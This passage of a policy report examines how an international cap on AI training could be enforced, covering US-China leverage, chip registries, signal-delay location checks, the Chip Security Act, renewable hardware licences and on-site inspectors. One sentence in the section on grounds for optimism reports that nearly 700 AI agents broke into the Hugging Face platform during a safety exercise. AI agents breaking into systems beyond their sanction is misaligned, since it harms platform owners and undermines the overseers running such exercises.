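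Outsiders can still press the smaller hosts, because none of them makes the most advanced chips entirely on its own and chips need replacing. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect violations even if some countries never joined. The United States applied this kind of pressure with its licence rule of November 2026, which quickly drew promises from Malaysia.

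A host state that already has a stock of chips is harder to pressure. It could use them to train a model that breaks the cap, and finish before a supplier's embargo hurt it.

### The United States and China as their own enforcers

The United States and China, which have the most chips and the strongest AI companies, would do most of the work of enforcing a cap. Each would have to stop its own leading firms from exceeding the cap, and no stronger state could make it do so. The Security Council couldn't either, since both countries have a veto. Under MIRI's plan, the two would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement, so at the start China would be the only other member able to object to an American violation.

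The US government can quickly stop an American AI company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but that order concerned access to finished models. The government probably has no clear legal power to halt a training run, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to grant it that power.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the rules proposed in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which appeared on 30 November. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test advanced models, and training or deployment could be blocked when a model's abilities passed set limits without matching safeguards. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

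A law like that would give an American official the power that the third step of the stop order requires, but it wouldn't commit the United States to anything abroad. Amodei pairs the law with a call to block chip shipments to China and cut off Chinese remote access, because he thinks a secure lead would let American companies be more careful. An official in Beijing would read that as a plan to slow China more than America.

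With no higher authority to appeal to, each power would have to rely on the pressure it could put on the other. In 1983, during the Cold War, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, at a site that the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow. Moscow claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation only in October 1989, after Washington had refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and then dismantled it. Pressure between equals worked without military force, but it took six years. The radar never went into operation in that time, whereas an AI model could finish training in a month and could not be dismantled as easily.

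The injured party could respond faster by resuming its own AI training. This threat is attractive because it requires no court or outside enforcer, but carrying it out would end the agreement. Its rival would know that the injured party might overlook small violations to avoid that result.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed agreement to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. Such alliances didn't need an enforcer because each member thought it would lose more if the other failed. The comparison holds only if both governments come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. Scher and colleagues wrote that this was not yet the case, and they said so again in the July 2026 version.

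### Grounds for optimism and for doubt

Most of the evidence that a limit could be enforced concerns finding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips, and only three firms produce the fast memory the chips need. Parties to a treaty could count new chips at a handful of factories, mostly in places with competent customs services and close ties to the United States.

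Controls at chip factories would still require the consent of the authorities where the factories are located, including those in Taipei. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and objects to anything that treats it as a state, so an agreement that depended on inspecting TSMC would have to settle who was entitled to let the inspectors in. Factory controls also wouldn't cover the 20 million chips already delivered.

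Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Epoch has publicly located sites holding only about 15% of the world's advanced chips, but it looked only for the largest sites, and governments have better satellites and can demand building permits. Detection may become harder as training needs fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a little over two years, and its data centre could then be mistaken for a warehouse. They propose restricting the research behind that progress, but a host would find this the hardest part of the plan to police.

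Fear is the only hopeful factor that bears directly on whether anyone will act, and leaders in both China and the United States feel it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wants the two countries to always keep AI under human control. Baker and colleagues cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a shock can bring rivals together quickly. A modest shock came in July 2026, when nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Two months later the United States and China agreed on a warning channel, but by November they were arguing about chips again. A cap would presumably require a much worse shock.

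The potential gain from AI is unusually large, so host states would have to give up more under an international limit than under most of the restrictions they have failed to enforce. Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. By stopping, a government in that position would give up a chance to win, and the leading government would give up its lead.

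A company that complies with the cap can still look suspicious, because it has good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from model weights worth billions of dollars, and a company breaking the cap would give the same reason. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

Military use of AI would be even harder to limit. In November 2026, UN talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human control ended with an agreement to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Governments that won't accept binding limits on the weapons themselves are unlikely to open the computers that train them to inspection. A cap that exempted military data centres would let a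 state move a forbidden training run into one, but the armed forces would oppose signing a cap that covered those centres.

Challenge inspections, a partial solution from arms control, let one state demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another at short notice. MIRI's plan relies on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has given its members this right since 1997, though none is known to have used it. Its rules let the host conceal unrelated secrets before inspectors enter.

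## Technical controls that reduce reliance on host authorities

Even a challenge inspection requires the host state to let inspectors in. Engineers and lawmakers have therefore looked for ways to shift some enforcement work to chipmakers, foreign regulators or the chips themselves. Each tool takes over one of the host's tasks but still relies on the host for another.

| Tool | Host task it takes over | Task it leaves to the host |
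|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Finding out who bought which chips | Visiting the site to count them |
| Location check | Noticing that chips have left | Getting them back |
| Renewable hardware licence | Entering a building to switch chips off | Securing saved models and evidence |
| Supplier refusal | Blocking the next delivery | Dealing with chips already installed |
| Resident inspectors | Recognising and counting equipment | Admitting the inspectors and acting on their reports |

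### Chip registries

A chip registry is a database that lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. Owners report every sale and move. With a registry, Malaysia's trade ministry would not have had to ask Washington who was buying Nvidia chips, and a customs officer at Kuala Lumpur airport could look up a server before deciding whether to hold it.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess whether each tool would still work as data centres get smaller, though they don't rate the tools for readiness. They expect the tracking of new chips to work at any size, because so few factories make them. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Even after a thorough search of ownership records, Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

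An unregistered data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment much like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Drones can observe sites more closely than satellites, but they need access to the host's airspace, and local utilities hold the electricity readings that might reveal a small site. Outsiders therefore depend on the host most when a site is hard to find on their own. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside legal and sovereignty disputes, which could stop the search even for a much larger site.

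### What a signal delay can show

Owners can lie to a registry, so some proposals would check a chip's location by timing a signal. A landmark server, meaning one at a known and trusted place, sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. In general:

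maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from its reply time, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Suppose a chip is 300 km away, its cable route is 50% longer than the straight line, and the equipment adds 1 ms. The reply takes 5.5 ms, which shows only that the chip is within 550 km.

The next table applies the formula to Southeast Asia. Distances are approximate and leave out disputed islands in the South China Sea.

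| Landmark server | What the check must rule out | Distance | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The chip is in China (Hainan) | 1,950 km | 19.5 ms |
| Bangkok | The chip is in China (Yunnan) | 830 km | 8.3 ms |
| Hanoi | The chip is in China (Guangxi) | 140 km | 1.4 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | The chip is in Singapore | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Johor Bahru | The chip is in Singapore | 1 km | 0.01 ms |

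If a chip sold to a data centre in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 10 ms, it must be within 1,000 km of that server, so it isn't in China, but it could have left Malaysia for Singapore or Jakarta. The same reply to a server in Bangkok would not rule out southern Yunnan. The Singapore result may satisfy an American official who only wants to know whether the chip has reached China. But a Malaysian officer enforcing the export permit needs to know whether it has crossed the strait to Singapore, and no practical delay measurement can show that.

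*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of setting up chip location verification and running it for several years at under US$1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100.

However, a chip can't reply when it is switched off, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay checks give little information during shipping and storage, which is when Malaysian customs found the 102 servers. It suggests using the checks as a first alert, followed by a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. The checks also depend on the chip's signing key staying secret and its software staying intact. Like serial-number checks, they can't detect remote users.

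Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method, in which neighbouring chips regularly confirm each other's presence. Outsiders would learn if chips went missing from the group without learning where the group is. A host that dislikes foreign tracking might find this easier to accept.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some check on exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee later approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

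Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version from June 2026, gives the commerce secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo. It could be:

- regular audits at the buyer's site
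- regular statements from a trusted company, normally an American one, that it still has all its chips
- location checks by signal delay
- another method that the secretary finds convincing.

The secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require anyone who makes, sells or guards the chips to supply this information. That would amount to an American registry of chips in other countries. The department could require companies to report failed checks to BIS after they have had a reasonable time to make repairs.

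Huizenga's version gives host authorities no duties or powers, but host-country laws could still conflict with it. A data-protection law might forbid a company to send customer details to the US government, so the amendment directs the department to work out how the rules would apply in countries with such laws.

The Act had not become law by 4 December 2026. That day Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders had agreed to include it, with minimal changes, in the final version of the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed the day before. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. If the president signed the bill on 31 December and the June deadlines survived, draft regulations would be due in late September 2027 and final ones by the end of that year.

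### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* supports this security argument with the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in the 1990s that gave officials a way to read messages. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in it.

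The company also told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fake the results, according to a Semafor report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). In March 2026, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible".

*The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in it directs the secretary to require them and leaves the secretary's other powers unchanged. But a location check doesn't need a kill switch, so Nvidia's argument against kill switches doesn't apply to location checks. The worry about hackers is stronger, since any software that reports to outsiders gives attackers another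 possible way in.

*The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, concedes that software location checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware would be. It argues that they would still deter large diversions, because a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is weaker for a cargo of 30 servers, which would contain far fewer chips.

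Nvidia's conduct has weakened its claim that tracking is infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that some overseas companies that rent out AI computing would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. It also promised site checks after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

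The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to a customer that doesn't comply.

### Licences that chips need to keep running

Unlike location tracking, a renewable hardware licence would restrict a chip's use. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, checks for a digitally signed permit covering a set period or amount of computing. When the permit runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new one. The owner can load it as a file, so the data centre doesn't have to be online. With remote disabling, by contrast, the chip keeps running until a stop command reaches it.

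The length of the licence determines how much time a violator has. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s took 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. An operator with a 30-day licence could finish that run before the next renewal. If licences lasted a week and inspectors raised the alarm on day 3, the regulator could refuse the next renewal without action by any minister, judge or police officer in the host state. The run would then stop by day 10 at the latest, about a third of the way through.

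Licences could also reduce smuggling without any arrests, since few buyers would pay much for a server that will stop working within a week. But a licence that simply expires would stop a hospital's work as well as a forbidden training run on the same chips. The partly trained model would remain on the operator's disks, and someone would have to enter the building to secure it.

Offline licensing and kill switches are less mature than location checking. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which three include offline licensing and four include kill switches. Baker and colleagues think operators will probably be able to get around controls built into chips until engineers make substantial progress, and that owners may have to replace insecure chips. A requirement on new chips would therefore take years to reach most chips in use.

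Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting.

### Who controls the off switch

If an American agency issued the licences, it could shut down a bank's servers in Kuala Lumpur or a university's in São Paulo during a dispute unrelated to AI. Host governments have reason to take this seriously, because a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to cut off their residents' access to two AI models. A hardware licence would extend that power to machines that local companies own.

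In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. The Korea Times reports that Beijing has since accused Congress of turning trade and technology into weapons through the Chip Security Act and two related bills.

Other hosts could forbid data centres to install chips that a foreign government can switch off. They could also buy from Huawei, or insist on licences that last for years, which would remove most of the benefit. A host that depends on Nvidia might accept the terms for now while paying for a domestic substitute. US controls could then work very well but cover a shrinking share of the world's chips.

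Sharing control over chip shutdowns might make them more acceptable. Engineers could build the joint approval that Baker and colleagues suggest into the signature the chip checks. Suppose five governments hold keys and any three can order a shutdown. Suppose also, for illustration, that each government would support a justified shutdown 70% of the time and an abusive one 20% of the time. If they decide independently, at least three will support the justified shutdown 84% of the time and the abusive one 6% of the time. Both results are better than if one government decided alone. But allies seldom decide independently, and a bloc of three could act as one government.

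The effect of a disagreement among three governments also depends on whether data centres run or shut down by default. It could shut down compliant data centres if all three must sign every renewal, but would let a violator continue if all three must sign a stop command.

The hardest decision is whether the host should have a veto. A veto would allow the host to protect a favoured company by withholding its signature, so the requesting party would again depend on the host's political will. But removing the veto would allow foreigners to shut down part of the host's economy over its objection. As a compromise, the other parties could order a short pause without the host, while a longer shutdown would need the host's consent or a ruling from an independent panel.

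### When the supplier refuses

A supplier can enforce a restriction without the host's permission by declining to sell. Yet five months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, the company still imported roughly US$787 million worth of GB300 processors, at least 17,544 in all, according to Malaysian trade records cited in a Bloomberg report that Freedom Bunker relayed. The records don't show who sold them. The chips may have come through server makers or resellers, and Nvidia would also have to persuade those companies not to sell, or check that they don't.

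Refusing service would disable chips only slowly. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unplanned interruptions during a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100 graphics chips, and attributed about 59% of them to the chips. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, about 10% of the chips would fail each year, and almost three-quarters would still work after three years without replacements.

Chip-making machines depend more on their makers, whose engineers visit to maintain them. Another bill in the defence package, the Match Act, would originally have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reports that negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission. Refusing service can therefore slow a country's production of new chips, but it has little effect on chips already in a data centre.

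### Inspectors who live on site

Permanent international inspectors would replace occasional end-use checks with continuous observation. They could count chips, watch deliveries and respond to an alarm within minutes, and the host would not need its own specialists to recognise the equipment. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at one site takes about ten people, allowing for shifts and leave, so 20 large sites would need about 200.

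The arrangement has worked between rivals. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They stayed until 2001. Each government knew that if it obstructed the other's inspectors, its own could be obstructed in return. Malaysia would have no assurance of reciprocal treatment if inspectors came to Johor but not to Texas.

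Inspectors can stay only as long as the host state lets them. At the end of 2002, North Korea expelled the international inspectors monitoring its frozen nuclear reactor at Yongbyon and restarted the reactor about two months later. The expulsion gave other governments a clear warning, but the inspectors had no power to stop the restart.

### After the alarm

Better monitoring could create more work for host authorities than it saves. If a million chips had to report daily and 0.1% failed to for harmless reasons, such as repairs or a broken connection, officials would receive 1,000 false alarms a day. Software could filter out most of them and flag cases such as 500 chips at one site going offline together, but someone would still have to visit the site. BIS's single regional officer couldn't investigate many such cases, while local inspectors could arrive the same day if they had a legal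 right to enter.

Finding a chip isn't enough to recover it either. Gigabyte's serial numbers identified the rack of Blackwell chips in Shanghai, but only the Chinese authorities could seize it, and they consider the American controls illegitimate. If the rack had stopped in Penang, Malaysian officers could have seized it, provided a law covered it and a court accepted the tracking data. A judge would want to know how the tracking system works and how often it is wrong, and the witness who could explain that would probably be an engineer in California.

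A hardware licence could have made the rack useless without anyone having to recover it, but the people who sent it would remain free. They could order more servers through a new company the following week, unless a prosecutor in a country where they live or do business brought charges.
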